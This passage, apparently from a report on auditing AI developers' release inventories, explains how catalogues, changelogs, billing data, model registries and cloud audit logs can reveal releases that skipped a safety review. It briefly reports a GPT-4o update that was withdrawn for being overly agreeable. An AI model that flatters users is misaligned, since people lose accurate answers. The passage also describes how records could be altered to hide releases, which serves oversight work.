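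Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. He also noticed that the PCAOB gave all four firms' previous reports the same date, while the latest ones were dated over a span of nine weeks. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

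His calculation is good evidence against luck, but it can't distinguish better audits from more lenient inspections or a change in which audits the PCAOB selected. The PCAOB warns that its mix of audits varies and that results are not necessarily comparable over time.

Kramer had also asked why the PCAOB had not published a staff study of the improvement. In October 2026 its staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*; Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The report is relevant, but it comes from the organisation whose leniency is in question. BDO's deficiency rate fell from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton's from 48% to 33%, as either explanation would predict.

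The number of companies that later have to correct their accounts would be better evidence, because errors can come to light without an inspector. Until that number is available, the 2023 and 2024 counts are probably a more reliable indication of how often large firms fail to test data than the low counts for 2025.

### Governments' lists of their own AI

Several governments keep lists of the AI they use, and public auditors have checked some of them. These lists record uses of AI, such as a tool that sorts benefit claims, rather than model releases. One model can serve dozens of uses, and a model can change several times without any change to the list, so error rates from these lists can't be applied to release inventories. But the people who compile the government lists face a similar problem, because they depend on many separate teams to report what they have and to decide whether it counts.

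An executive order of December 2020 told US federal agencies to compile yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. GAO checked these inventories against federal guidance and found that only 5 of the 20 agencies had given all the required information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

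Most of these faults concern accuracy, and GAO's check could not determine how many uses the agencies left out. The result therefore does not show that three-quarters of the lists were incomplete.

The lists have since grown quickly. In a July 2025 report on generative AI, GAO found that the AI uses reported by 11 selected agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that their reported generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Agencies were adopting more AI, but some of the growth could also come from better reporting of older systems, and the totals alone don't show how much came from each.

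The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to a real completeness test in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). It compiled its own list by asking government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and 70 of them reported 433 systems. It then tried to trace those systems to the government's public algorithm register and found only 5% of them there, or about 22.

The Netherlands did not yet have a general legal duty to register, and many of the systems were still experiments, so not all of the missing 95% were violations. The court's count relied on what organisations chose to report, so the true total may have been higher than 433. Even so, anyone who sampled only from the register could not have selected about 411 of the systems that the organisations knew about.

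## What do API catalogues, changelogs and public announcements show?

The Dutch auditors had to ask 70 organisations which AI systems they used. An auditor of an AI developer can begin without asking anyone, by reading the API catalogues, changelogs and announcements that the developer publishes for customers. Their writers want to keep customers' software running or attract new users, and have no need to show that a safety review took place. But every such record leaves out some releases, and a few contain plain mistakes.

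### API catalogues

Developers' systems automatically return an API catalogue on request so that programmers can check which model names will work. A model should appear there once customers can call it, even if the developer forgot to announce it.

OpenAI's *List models* documents five fields for each model. The "id" is the name that customers put in their requests, "object" is always the word "model", and "owned_by" is the organisation that owns the model. The "shutdown_date" is the day the model will stop working, if OpenAI has announced one. The "created" field is when the model was created, in seconds since the start of 1970.

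A model's creation and release can be days apart. In a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a member gave the creation date of gpt-audio-1.5 as 20 February 2026, but OpenAI's *Changelog* dates its release to 23 February. A safety review on 21 February would look a day late if judged by the creation date, although it would have come two days before customers got the model.

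The creation-time field does not show when an alias is switched to a different snapshot. OpenAI repointed the alias gpt-audio-mini to a newer snapshot on 13 January 2026, but in July the catalogue still gave the alias's creation time as 3 October 2025. None of the five fields in a catalogue entry identifies the snapshot behind an alias, so the model a customer uses can change while its entry stays the same.

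Anthropic's *List Models* documents eleven fields. Its "created_at" field gives the time of release, which is closer to what an auditor needs. If the release date is unknown, Anthropic may enter an "epoch value", a placeholder such as 1 January 1970, which the auditor should treat as blank. Other fields give the model's status (active, deprecated or retired), deprecation date and planned retirement date. In October 2025, looking up a single model returned only four fields, none of which covered retirement.

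Anthropic's API returns 20 models at a time unless the request asks for more. The main table in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* had 25 current and recently retired models on 3 December 2026, so an auditor who saved only the first page of API results could miss several.

### Why one copy a year is not enough

OpenAI's catalogue lists only the models available when it is queried. OpenAI released gpt-5.2-codex on 14 January 2026 and shut it down on 23 July. It released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March and set its shutdown for 10 August. An auditor who queried the catalogue on 31 December would see neither model, and would have no reason to look for them in the inventory. Anthropic's catalogue also leaves out retired models by default, but an auditor can retrieve them by specifying that stage in the request.

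The remedy is to take dated copies through the year. If a model is available for d days and the auditor takes a copy every T days, the chance of catching it is

d / T, or 100% if d is at least T,

assuming that the launch date has nothing to do with the copying schedule. Monthly copies would certainly have caught gpt-5.2-codex, which was available for 190 days. They would catch a model withdrawn after four days only about 13% of the time, and weekly copies about 57%. A short program can take a copy every day at almost no cost, so there is little reason to do it less often. Daily copies also show when each model first appeared, to within a day, without relying on the developer's own dates.

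The auditor should send the request from their own account and save the raw response with a timestamp. Ideally the account looks like any other customer's, so that the developer can't tailor the response. An auditor appointed in December can't collect a response from March. Public web archives are unlikely to have one either, because both companies require an account key for the request, but a large customer might have kept old responses.

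### Models for approved customers only

Some of the models a safety auditor most wants to find are available only to approved customers. In August 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires separate approval and helps security specialists test whether an attack on a computer system works. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

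Neither company's reference page on its model list explains whether the list hides such models from accounts without approval. Calling a model by name can prove that it exists, but a failed call proves very little, because the error may not distinguish a missing model from a restricted one. When priyata.kaneria tried to use gpt-4o-audio, OpenAI's system responded that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it".

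An auditor can check whether the list from an ordinary account is missing anything by comparing it with the list from an approved account, perhaps with the help of a customer in the approval programme. If the approved account's list is longer, the ordinary list is incomplete and the auditor needs a copy of each. Until someone has made that comparison, it is safer to assume that the ordinary list is incomplete.

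### Deprecation pages

When developers decide to retire a model, they list it on a deprecation page so that customers can switch to another model before the old one stops working. Reviewers can therefore use the page to identify models that have disappeared from the catalogue, although it usually gives only the shutdown date, not the launch date.

On 3 August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* included a history going back to 2022, with an entry for gpt-5.2-codex. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed that history and kept only upcoming shutdowns. Auditors should therefore save dated copies of web pages too. OpenAI offers a plain-text version of each documentation page, so a program can easily compare two copies line by line. Anthropic's current page is more useful because it keeps a history back to 2024 and its main table includes active models and the restricted Mythos models.

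How much warning an auditor gets before a model is retired depends on the developer and the type of release. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, a promise that doesn't cover restricted models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most generally available models but may retire a preview with about two weeks' notice.

These pages also contain errors. In April 2026 OpenAI emailed customers a long list of models it would shut down. A user complained on the developer forum, in *Deprecation notice* (2026), that the list included gpt-4-turbo, which is an alias, but not the snapshot it pointed to, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. Customers couldn't tell whether OpenAI would shut down the model or only remove the alias. The same user noticed that gpt-4-1106-preview had a shutdown date of 23 October, although OpenAI had already shut it off on 26 March.

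OpenAI had added the missing snapshot by August, but gpt-4-1106-preview still appeared with both dates. The October date may apply only to versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), an explanation that a later post in the thread adopted. Aliases continued to cause confusion. In another forum thread, *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would remain available after its dated snapshot was shut down. OpenAI's November page lists the two together, with the same shutdown date.

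The April email, as the forum user reproduced it, listed 18 models for shutdown on 23 July, but the August page listed only 15 of them, omitting three dated snapshots of audio and voice models. The August page also listed the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 as shut down in July, while the November page lists it as usable until 6 January 2027. Either one of the pages is wrong or OpenAI brought the model back, in which case someone should decide whether that was a new release.

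A deprecations page can list a model that never existed. The forum member who answered priyata.kaneria said gpt-4o-audio never existed, because the real names all contained "preview". OpenAI's November page still lists it. If that is right, an auditor who looked for the name in the inventory would find no match, even though no release was missing. A deprecation entry is a good reason to look for a release, but the auditor should confirm the release in a changelog or a saved copy of the catalogue before counting it.

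### Changelogs

A changelog is a running list of changes for people who build software on the API. OpenAI dates each entry to the day and usually tags the models it affects, which makes the changelog the best public record of alias changes. On 13 January 2026, for example, OpenAI repointed the alias for its video model sora-2 to a snapshot from December and gave the name of the older snapshot for customers who wanted to keep it.

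Some entries are vaguer. The alias chat-latest points to a model that OpenAI currently uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the alias on 24 June and again on 6 August, but neither entry identifies the new snapshot. An auditor can tell when customers got a different model, but needs the developer's internal records to identify it.

Many entries are unrelated to releases, and a few are hard to classify. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the model was unchanged, so this was not a release. On 13 March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, which could improve some answers. That probably counts as making a changed model available, even though the name stayed the same. A developer could reasonably exclude such fixes from its inventory, but only under a rule it wrote down beforehand.

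Developers can also edit old entries. OpenAI tagged its 7 August changelog entry with the model name daybreak-red-latest in an August copy and gpt-daybreak-red-latest in the November copy. This may be a harmless correction, but an auditor with only the later copy wouldn't know that customers might have seen the earlier name.

### Release notes for apps

An auditor needs OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* as well as its API changelog, which is not meant to cover every change to ChatGPT. The release notes record that on 15 October 2026 OpenAI began to roll out two voice models, GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip. GPT-Live-1.1 reached the API on 19 November, but the API changelog had no entry for Quip as of 25 November, so a reconciliation based only on API records would miss it.

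The two dates for GPT-Live-1.1 are five weeks apart, so an inventory that gave only the API date could make a late safety review look timely.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* page includes models for the company's coding tools. One of them, GPT-5-Codex-Mini, became available in those tools but has no entry of its own in the API changelog. The notes also cover releases that the app's model menu can omit. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on a larger model, but did not add it to the menu.

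The notes also record releases that lasted only days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and on 29 April it announced that it had withdrawn the update because the model had become too agreeable. That June it rolled back a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The API changelog has no entry for either update. An auditor should look closely for releases like these, since a quick withdrawal suggests that pre-release checks missed a problem. A developer can also easily leave them off its list, because nobody is using them by the end of the year.

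Developers sometimes learn late that they have changed a model. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering at some settings, and accidentally reduced it at another setting too. It published an explanation on 4 February, after fixing the mistake. Whether or not the accidental reduction counts as a release, staff couldn't have listed it when it happened, because they didn't know about it.

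These notes don't always give an exact release date. OpenAI often rolls a model out over several days, so the published date may only be when the first users received it. The entry for GPT-5-Codex-Mini has no date.

Anthropic divides its notes similarly, with separate pages for its platform, the Claude apps and Claude Code, its coding tool. It announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together in the apps' *Release notes* on 1 September 2026, but mentioned only in the platform notes that Mythos 5.1 was for participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for approved customers. An auditor checking who got access would need to read both.

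### Blog posts and system cards

Companies write blog posts about launches they want people to notice. These posts are easy to find and often reach journalists within hours, so a developer would struggle to deny the release later. Minor updates rarely get a post, so blog posts are poor evidence for them. An update that causes public trouble may get one, however. OpenAI published two about the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

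System cards are weaker evidence of completeness, because they come from the safety process that the auditor is testing. A release that skipped the process probably has no card. Checking each card against the inventory is still worthwhile, because a card for a model that isn't listed there reveals a missing row.

A developer may review a model without publishing a separate system card for it. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, because the two share the same underlying model. For GPT-4.1, it published the results of its standard safety evaluations on a separate web page rather than in a system card. An auditor who counted system cards would therefore undercount releases.

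### Catalogues kept by other companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models made by other developers. Each keeps a catalogue for its customers and has no stake in whether the developer's release inventory is accurate. An auditor can open an account with the reseller and read the catalogue, so the developer never handles the evidence.

Amazon's catalogue is the most useful for dates. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models through its Bedrock service, and AWS's *ListFoundationModels* describes how customers can request a list of them. According to AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle*, each entry can include a "startOfLifeTime", when the model first became available, and times for later stages. The startOfLifeTime field is optional, so some entries may lack it.

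A model was released no later than the day a reseller began selling it, so an inventory that gives a later date is wrong. An earlier date may be correct, because the developer may have started selling the model before the reseller did. OpenAI, for example, put GPT-5.4 on its own API on 5 March 2026 and announced on 1 June, almost three months later, that it was available on Bedrock.

Bedrock also partly solves the problem of models that are launched and withdrawn within a year. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026, a model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months. One request at the end of December 2026 should therefore return every model launched on Bedrock that year before 7 September. For later launches, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's page for its end date. The auditor should repeat the request for each AWS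 region, because the available models vary by region.

These catalogues can include restricted models that the auditor can't use. AWS publishes the identifier for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes as available only to approved customers. Microsoft lists Claude Mythos Preview among the models on Foundry, its equivalent service, and marks it as a restricted research preview.

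Some resellers are less independent than others. Anthropic distinguishes services that partners run, such as Bedrock and one of two Claude services on Google Cloud, from those it runs itself, which include Claude on Foundry. Microsoft's entry, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, includes text that Anthropic evidently supplied, since it refers to "our commercial products (Anthropic API and Claude Code Enterprise)". The entry is still on another company's website, but an auditor should give it less weight than a launch time that Amazon recorded in its own system.

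Partners also set their own retirement dates. Google and Amazon can keep selling a Claude model after Anthropic has retired it from its own API, so customers can then get it only through a reseller. Microsoft, by contrast, retired one version of OpenAI's gpt-4o-realtime-preview on 26 March 2025, more than six months before OpenAI did. A model's absence from one catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it has gone from the others. The main limitation of reseller records is that they omit models that the developer sells only directly or offers only in its own app.

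### Copies made by outsiders

An auditor who starts late can get some help from websites that track releases. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* gives the date on the original notice and the date when Releasebot first detected it. The second date is useful because the developer can't change it. The site isn't always exact. It lists GPT-6.2 as arriving in the API on 18 November 2026, a day later than OpenAI's changelog does. endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software products retire, covers Claude models on Anthropic's API but leaves out the Claude app, Claude Code and the cloud resellers.

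Trackers like these mostly repeat what developers publish, so agreement between a tracker and a changelog is not independent evidence that the list of releases is complete. The trackers are most useful for recovering pages that the developer has since edited or deleted.

### How the records compare

These records can't be expected to show a model that only the developer's staff use. They also don't show how many customers used a model or what they paid, which requires billing data. The table lists the records from most to least independent of the team that keeps the release inventory, assuming the auditor collects each one directly. The order would change if the inventory team also wrote the changelog.

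| Record | Independence | Coverage | Date precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller's catalogue | High if the reseller runs the service; lower if the developer runs it or supplies the text | Only models sold through that company, sometimes including restricted ones | High on Bedrock where the launch time is present, but may be later than the first release |
| API catalogue, copied daily | Fairly high, because the developer's systems produce it automatically | Good for the API; may hide restricted models; misses app-only models and alias changes | To within a day from the copies; the developer's own field may be a creation time or a placeholder |
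| Outside tracker | High for the date first seen, low for content | Only what the developer published | Usually to the day |
| API changelog | Medium | Good for API launches and announced alias changes | To the day |
| App release notes | Medium | Good for app launches and some withdrawn updates | Usually to the day, but rollouts can take longer and some entries have no date |
| Deprecation page | Medium | Mainly models facing retirement; may drop old entries | To the day for shutdown, usually nothing for launch |
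| Blog post | Medium | Major launches and public failures | To the day |
| System card | Low, because it comes from the process under test | Mostly major models; one card can cover several releases | Publication date only, which may differ from the release date |

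## What do billing records and model registries show that public pages do not?

An auditor needs a company's internal records to find models that only staff use, or to learn how much customers use the others. Finance staff keep billing data, engineers keep a registry of model versions, and the servers that run the models can produce logs. A release missing from the inventory can still appear in any of these records, because billing customers and running models don't require the inventory.

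### From a request to an invoice

When a customer's program sends a request to a model, the developer's servers return an answer and write a usage record. The record typically includes the customer's account, the time, the model's name, and the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). A meter adds up these records for each account. The billing system matches each kind of use to a billing identifier, or SKU, which has a price. At the end of the month it puts the totals on an invoice, and the accounting system records the invoice as revenue.

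Billing data loses detail as it moves from usage records to invoices to the ledger. A usage record can name the exact snapshot, while an invoice line might name only a model family, and the ledger might have a single account called "API revenue". An auditor looking for releases should start from the usage records and use the invoices and the ledger to check that no usage records are missing.

Finance staff have their own reasons to keep billing records complete and accurate. The developer gives away computing time it has to pay for if the meter misses a model, and customers complain if it overcounts. A product manager who wants to skip a safety review can leave a model off the inventory, but would struggle to explain to finance why the company shouldn't charge for it.

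To test whether the usage table covers everything customers paid for, the auditor can price it and compare the result with the ledger:

expected revenue = sum of (units used × price) − credits and discounts.

Suppose the invented developer's usage table totals $96 million for the year, but its ledger shows $100 million of API revenue. Some of the $4 million difference may be minimum fees that customers owe even if they use nothing. It could also be revenue from a popular model that someone filtered out of the table.

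This comparison is bad at finding small releases. If three approved customers tried a cyberattack model for a month, it might bring in $20,000, or 0.02% of $100 million, and no finance team would investigate a difference of that size. So even when the totals agree, the auditor should look at every model name in the table, however little it earned.

A short query of billing records returns, for each model name, the first and last day of use, the number of requests, and the number of customer accounts. The first request from an outside account is usually better evidence of a public release than the first request of any kind, since staff normally test a model before customers get it.

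Customers have partial copies of the same data. OpenAI gives each customer a usage table with counts of requests and tokens, and OpenAI's *Costs* describes a separate table of daily spending. A customer willing to help could export both, and any model in that export should also be in the developer's internal table. OpenAI warns that usage and costs don't always reconcile perfectly because its systems record them slightly differently, and it recommends the costs table for financial purposes because that table matches the invoice. An auditor should expect similar differences in the developer's internal records and decide in advance how large a difference needs an explanation.

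### Public price lists

Cloud companies publish machine-readable price lists. If a company resells a developer's models, an auditor can check its list for new billing identifiers without asking the developer for anything.

Each AWS price list file gives its products' billing identifiers, descriptions, units of use, prices, and the dates those prices take effect. The file also has a version number and a publication time. According to AWS, users can search for price lists by effective date, so an auditor appointed in December may be able to retrieve the prices that applied in March. Most of the API catalogues in the previous section offer nothing similar.

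Microsoft's *Azure Retail Prices overview* describes an interface that requires no login. It returns product, billing and meter identifiers, but the date the price took effect is optional. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its price interface, documents a description of up to 256 characters and a price timeline for each billing identifier.

These lists can have gaps. Google Cloud provides negotiated prices through a separate interface, so a model that it sells only by private contract might not be on the public list. Before relying on any list, the auditor should look up two or three of the developer's models that the provider certainly sells. If those are missing, the absence of other models is not evidence that the provider doesn't sell them.

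### Where billing and releases differ

The first charge for a model can come weeks after its release. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, generally available to approved organisations on 8 September 2026 but did not start billing for it until 5 October. If the billing date were taken as the release date, a safety review on 20 September would seem to have come 15 days before release, although it would have come 12 days after general availability.

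Some releases never appear on an invoice. On 16 November OpenAI gave approved organisations free use of a classifier that helps them find images of child sexual abuse. Since 28 October, eligible ChatGPT subscribers have also been able to claim up to $500 a month in API credits, so a customer might use a new model and pay nothing extra. Usage records can still cover free use if the system meters all use, whatever the price. The auditor should ask whether it does, and should refuse an extract that finance staff have limited to chargeable use.

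Billing identifiers are also a poor way to count models. On 17 November OpenAI added two slower, cheaper processing options for several models, including GPT-6 Luna, which gives Luna at least three sets of rates. Luna has separate rates for input, cached input, writing to the cache, and output, and these differ for long prompts. If each price had its own billing identifier, Luna would have 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 of them. Different models can also share the same rates. When OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare in September, it charged for both at the token rates of an older model, GPT Image 2. A billing system that grouped use by rate might not show either as a new product.

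Prices can change without any release. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and replaced one fast processing service with another, automatically moving existing requests to the new service. An auditor who treated each new price or service name as a release would have several unmatched items to investigate that day, none of which corresponded to a new model.

The hardest cases are changes to a model that keeps its name and price. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Such a fix need not change a customer's bill. But if customers should repeat their tests, it is reasonable to ask whether the developer repeated its own safety tests, and the evidence for that is in engineering records.

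### What a model registry records

A registry records the versions of each model and which ones staff have cleared for use. A promotion is a change in a version's status, for example from testing to production. The largest AI developers may have built their own registries, but the public documentation for three common products is a good guide to what an auditor should ask about.

MLflow is open-source software for managing models. Each registered model has a name and numbered versions, starting at 1. Staff can give one version an alias such as "champion" and write their programs to use whichever version has it. They can also add tags, such as a "validation_status" tag that they change from "pending" to "approved" after a check.

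MLflow also used to have fixed stages, and staff promoted a model by moving a version into the "Production" stage. MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* says that stages were deprecated in version 2.9.0, after complaints that they were inflexible, and will eventually be removed. Staff might now promote a model by moving an alias, changing a tag, or copying a version from a staging model to a separate production model. An auditor who searches only for the "Production" stage could therefore get no results, even if the company releases models often.

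Amazon SageMaker AI, AWS's service for building and running models, records whether a model version is pending, approved or rejected. At companies that use AWS's project templates, approving a version automatically deploys it, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. Rejecting a previously approved version automatically deploys the latest version that is still approved, so a rejection can also change which model users get.

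An "approved" status in a model registry is weak evidence of a safety review. AWS explains how a company can write code that sets the status based on a model's evaluation score, without human review. The auditor needs to find out whether a person approved the model and, if so, what they checked.

Google Cloud's model registry was part of Vertex AI until this year. Waters (2026), in *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, reported that Google had turned Vertex AI into a broader product with a new name, which Google's current documentation also uses. According to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*, one version of each model must always have the "default" alias, and commands that don't specify a version use that one. If someone deletes the default version, the alias moves automatically to the next most recent one. An auditor looking for alias changes in this registry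 should therefore check deletions too.

### Who promoted a model, and when

A registry mostly shows its entries as they are on the day of the query. To find out who moved an alias in May, the auditor usually needs a change log.

AWS keeps such a log in its CloudTrail service, which records the user, time, action and IP address for each request. SageMaker also sends a notice when an approval status changes or a model goes into service, according to AWS's *Events that Amazon SageMaker AI sends to Amazon EventBridge*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists which actions in Google's registry go into which log.

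| Log | Default setting | What it can show | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail, management events | On | Who created or changed models and endpoints | The built-in history covers 90 days and one region at a time |
| AWS CloudTrail, data events | Off | Calls to a running model | Costs extra; omits the parameters of ordinary requests |
| SageMaker notices | Sent automatically, but the company must arrange to keep them | Changes in approval status; models going into service | One change can produce several notices |
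| Google Cloud, Admin Activity | Always on | Uploads, alias changes, deletions and deployments | A project's log covers only that project |
| Google Cloud, Data Access | Off | Requests to a running model | Some users can see the other logs but not this one |

The 90-day limit is a serious problem for an annual audit. If an auditor opens the built-in CloudTrail history on 5 January, the earliest entry will date from about 7 October. To keep events for longer, the developer must set up its own archive in advance, and an archive that covers a single region will miss models running in other regions. The start of the year is a good time to ask about the archive, because the developer can still fix any problem with it.

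Google's Admin Activity log is stronger evidence because customers can't turn it off. If it records a deployment in May and the inventory lists no release that month, the developer can't easily argue that the log is wrong.

MLflow's own records can be less detailed. In the sample output in its guide, the user field is empty, and the last-updated time shows only the most recent edit. Databricks' *List transition requests* covers a hosted version of MLflow that records who requested each change to a model's stage and when. But the list it describes includes only open requests, so an already approved promotion would not appear. An auditor might have to look for the person and date in the access logs of the server that runs the registry.

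### Deleted and renamed versions

Staff can remove entries from all three registries. A deleted version no longer appears in SageMaker's list, according to AWS's *Delete a Model Version*. Staff can also delete a whole group once it is empty, according to AWS's *Delete a Model Group*. Deletions in MLflow are irrevocable, according to MLflow. Staff can also rename a registered model in MLflow, so an auditor searching for the old name might wrongly conclude that the model is gone.

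Gaps in version numbers can reveal deleted versions. In both MLflow and SageMaker, version numbers start at 1 and go up with each new version, according to AWS's *Model Registry Models, Model Versions, and Model Groups*. If a model has versions 1, 2, 4 and 5, someone probably deleted version 3, and the change log should show who did it and when. This check can't find a deleted version that was the newest in its group, because deleting it leaves no gap.

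A gap in version numbers can also have a harmless cause. MLflow's guide includes a script for moving models to a different registry. If the old registry has no version 3, the script creates a dummy version 3 in the new one and immediately deletes it, so that later version numbers still match. The new registry's log will then show a deletion, even though there was never a model there. Most gaps probably come from failed experiments, and the auditor only needs to know whether anyone used the missing version before it disappeared.

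### Serving a model without promoting it

An auditor could extract every promotion from a registry and still miss releases, because a server may run a model without checking its status. In MLflow, a program can load a model version by its number, whatever its aliases or tags. Someone can also save a model as an ordinary file and register it later, or never.

SageMaker also lets a developer put a model into service without an entry in the registry, unless the developer has set up its own block. One sample log entry in AWS's documentation records the creation of a model from a packaged program and a set of permissions, and doesn't include a registry version or approval status.

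Some companies avoid promoting models. For mature teams, MLflow recommends promoting the code that trains a model, then retraining the model in the production system. Each training run can then put a new version directly into production, so the auditor has to look for new versions in production instead of changes of status. Retraining a frontier model this way would be too expensive, but a developer might well retrain a small classifier that filters users' requests.

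A registry is therefore good evidence of what staff meant to release. For what users received, the auditor has to look at the servers.

### Serving configurations and request logs

A serving configuration specifies which models the servers run and what share of traffic each one receives. Programs send requests to an endpoint, a fixed address whose configuration staff can change. The history of these changes shows when each model began handling requests, even when it replaced another model under the same alias.

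An update notice can also show a gradual launch. In AWS's sample notice, one server runs the new configuration for a 600-second trial while three still run the old one. If that server handles customers' requests, the release begins with the trial, even if most customers don't get the new configuration until the next day.

Tracing an endpoint to its model can take several steps. The CloudTrail entry for a new endpoint records who created it and when, along with the names of the endpoint and its configuration, but not the model. The auditor has to look up the configuration to get the model's name, and then look up the model to find its files. If staff have since deleted the configuration, the log entry for its creation may be the only remaining link between the endpoint and the model.

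Request logs are the closest record to actual use. Each entry should show when someone called an endpoint and which account they used, and the configuration history shows which model was behind the endpoint at the time. The auditor doesn't need the text of the requests. This helps with privacy and means that AWS's omission of request parameters does little harm here.

For models that only staff use, a request log may be the only good evidence of a release. Staff don't receive invoices, there is no announcement, and a team might never register an experimental version. Suppose the log shows that six people from the evaluation team used a new coding model each day in April, and that 400 engineers used it each day from 12 May. The model had gone from testing to general staff use, so the inventory should list a release on or near 12 May. The number of users at which testing becomes a release is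 a matter of judgement, so the developer should set it before anyone looks at the data.

Request logs are also the records most likely to be missing. On both AWS and Google Cloud, the developer has to turn on logging of requests to its models. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* confirms this for use of model endpoints. Logging every request costs money, and the developer doesn't need the logs for billing when the users are its own staff. If the logs were never kept, an auditor can ask for daily totals by model and account, which are much cheaper to keep and come from other monitoring tools.

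### Extracting the data

Suppose an auditor asks for "all promotions in 2026" and receives a spreadsheet with 52 rows. The engineer who made it might have left out a project, a region or a month, and the auditor couldn't tell from the spreadsheet alone. The auditor therefore needs to control how the records are extracted as well as check the result.

The safest approach is for the auditor to write the query. If the system is too unfamiliar, an engineer can write it and the auditor can check each condition. A filter such as "status = approved" would remove every model that staff served without approval. An even worse mistake is to join the registry to the release inventory in the same query. The most common type of join keeps only the rows that appear in both tables, so it would remove the releases the auditor is trying to find.

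The auditor should then watch the query run on the live system, or run it from a read-only account, and save the output directly. If the engineer runs it alone and emails the file later, the auditor can't know what happened in between. The working papers should include the full text of the query, the system's name, the account that ran it, the time, and every filter, including any the engineer set on screen.

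Default settings and version differences can silently shorten a result. Microsoft's price interface returns at most 1,000 records at a time, so a list with 3,400 needs four requests. An auditor should always suspect that a result of exactly 1,000 rows is incomplete. In the newer version of that interface, filters are case-sensitive, so a search that used to work can come back empty. One of Google's command-line tools needs an extra setting to return log entries more than a day old. MLflow warns that searches may miss results when a user's software is version 2.21.0 or newer and the server's is older.

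Time zones can change the year in which a release is recorded. If a developer in California released a model at 6 p.m. on 31 December 2025, a log in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) would date it 2 a.m. on 1 January 2026. The auditor should convert all times to one zone before applying the cut-off rule. Billing queries can also miss the last day of the year. OpenAI's costs interface includes a query's start time but excludes its end time, so an auditor who wants all of 2026 has to enter midnight at the start of 1 January 2027 as the end time. Midnight at the start of 31 December would leave out that day.

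Next, the auditor compares the number of rows in the saved file with a count from a separate, simpler query run inside the system without the same filters. The two should match after allowing for rows the filters should have removed. For billing data, the total charges should also agree with the invoices. It also helps to look up several known releases, including one the developer later withdrew and one few customers could use. If the public changelog lists a launch on 5 November and the extract doesn't, something is wrong with the extract, the changelog or the auditor's understanding of them. The auditor could also ask an engineer to promote a dummy model, then check that it appears in the next extract.

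The auditor should check two things about access rights. The first is whether the account that ran the query could see all the relevant records, since most systems hide records from users who aren't allowed to see them. On Google Cloud, a user with the basic "Logs Viewer" role can read the log of deployments but normally can't read the log of requests, so an extract from that account could contain no requests to a model that hundreds of people had used. The second is whether the query covered secret projects, because a developer may restrict knowledge of its most capable model to a small team. The auditor should get a list of all projects and accounts from an administrator and confirm that the query reached each of them.

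The other test is whether the team that keeps the release inventory can also change the records it is checked against. If that team can delete registry versions, turn off request logging or edit the archive where CloudTrail saves its files, agreement between the inventory and those records is weaker evidence that the inventory is complete. A list of people with those permissions is useful only if it covers the whole year, because someone could have been able to delete entries in June and lost that permission by December.

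### Testing the extracts themselves

Like the release inventory, these extracts are all information produced by the entity, so paragraph .10 of AS 1105 would require the same testing for them. This could seem to lead to an endless series of tests, because each test would rely on a record that also needs testing.

In practice the series can end at evidence that the developer doesn't control. For billing data, customers have their own copies of the invoices and banks have records of the payments, so an auditor can check whether the developer's usage table accounts for what customers paid. For registries and servers on a rented cloud, the evidence can be a log that the cloud company keeps and the developer can't alter, such as Google's Admin Activity log. That log would still cover only the projects the auditor knows about.

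A developer that runs models on its own machines may have no such outside log. The auditor can still compare the registry, the serving configurations and the request log, because a model carelessly omitted from one will often appear in another. But if the same small group can edit all three, agreement between the records is weak evidence against deliberate concealment.

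## How are the records matched to the list?

After extracting these records, an auditor has to work out which entries describe the same release. One model can appear as "GPT-6 Astra" in an announcement, gpt-6-astra in OpenAI's API and us.openai.gpt-6-astra at Amazon. A short program can compare thousands of names in a second, but the auditor first has to decide which dates to include and what counts as one release. These decisions can change the result more than anything the program does, so the auditor should write them down before seeing any matches.

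### Fixing the period and the cut-off

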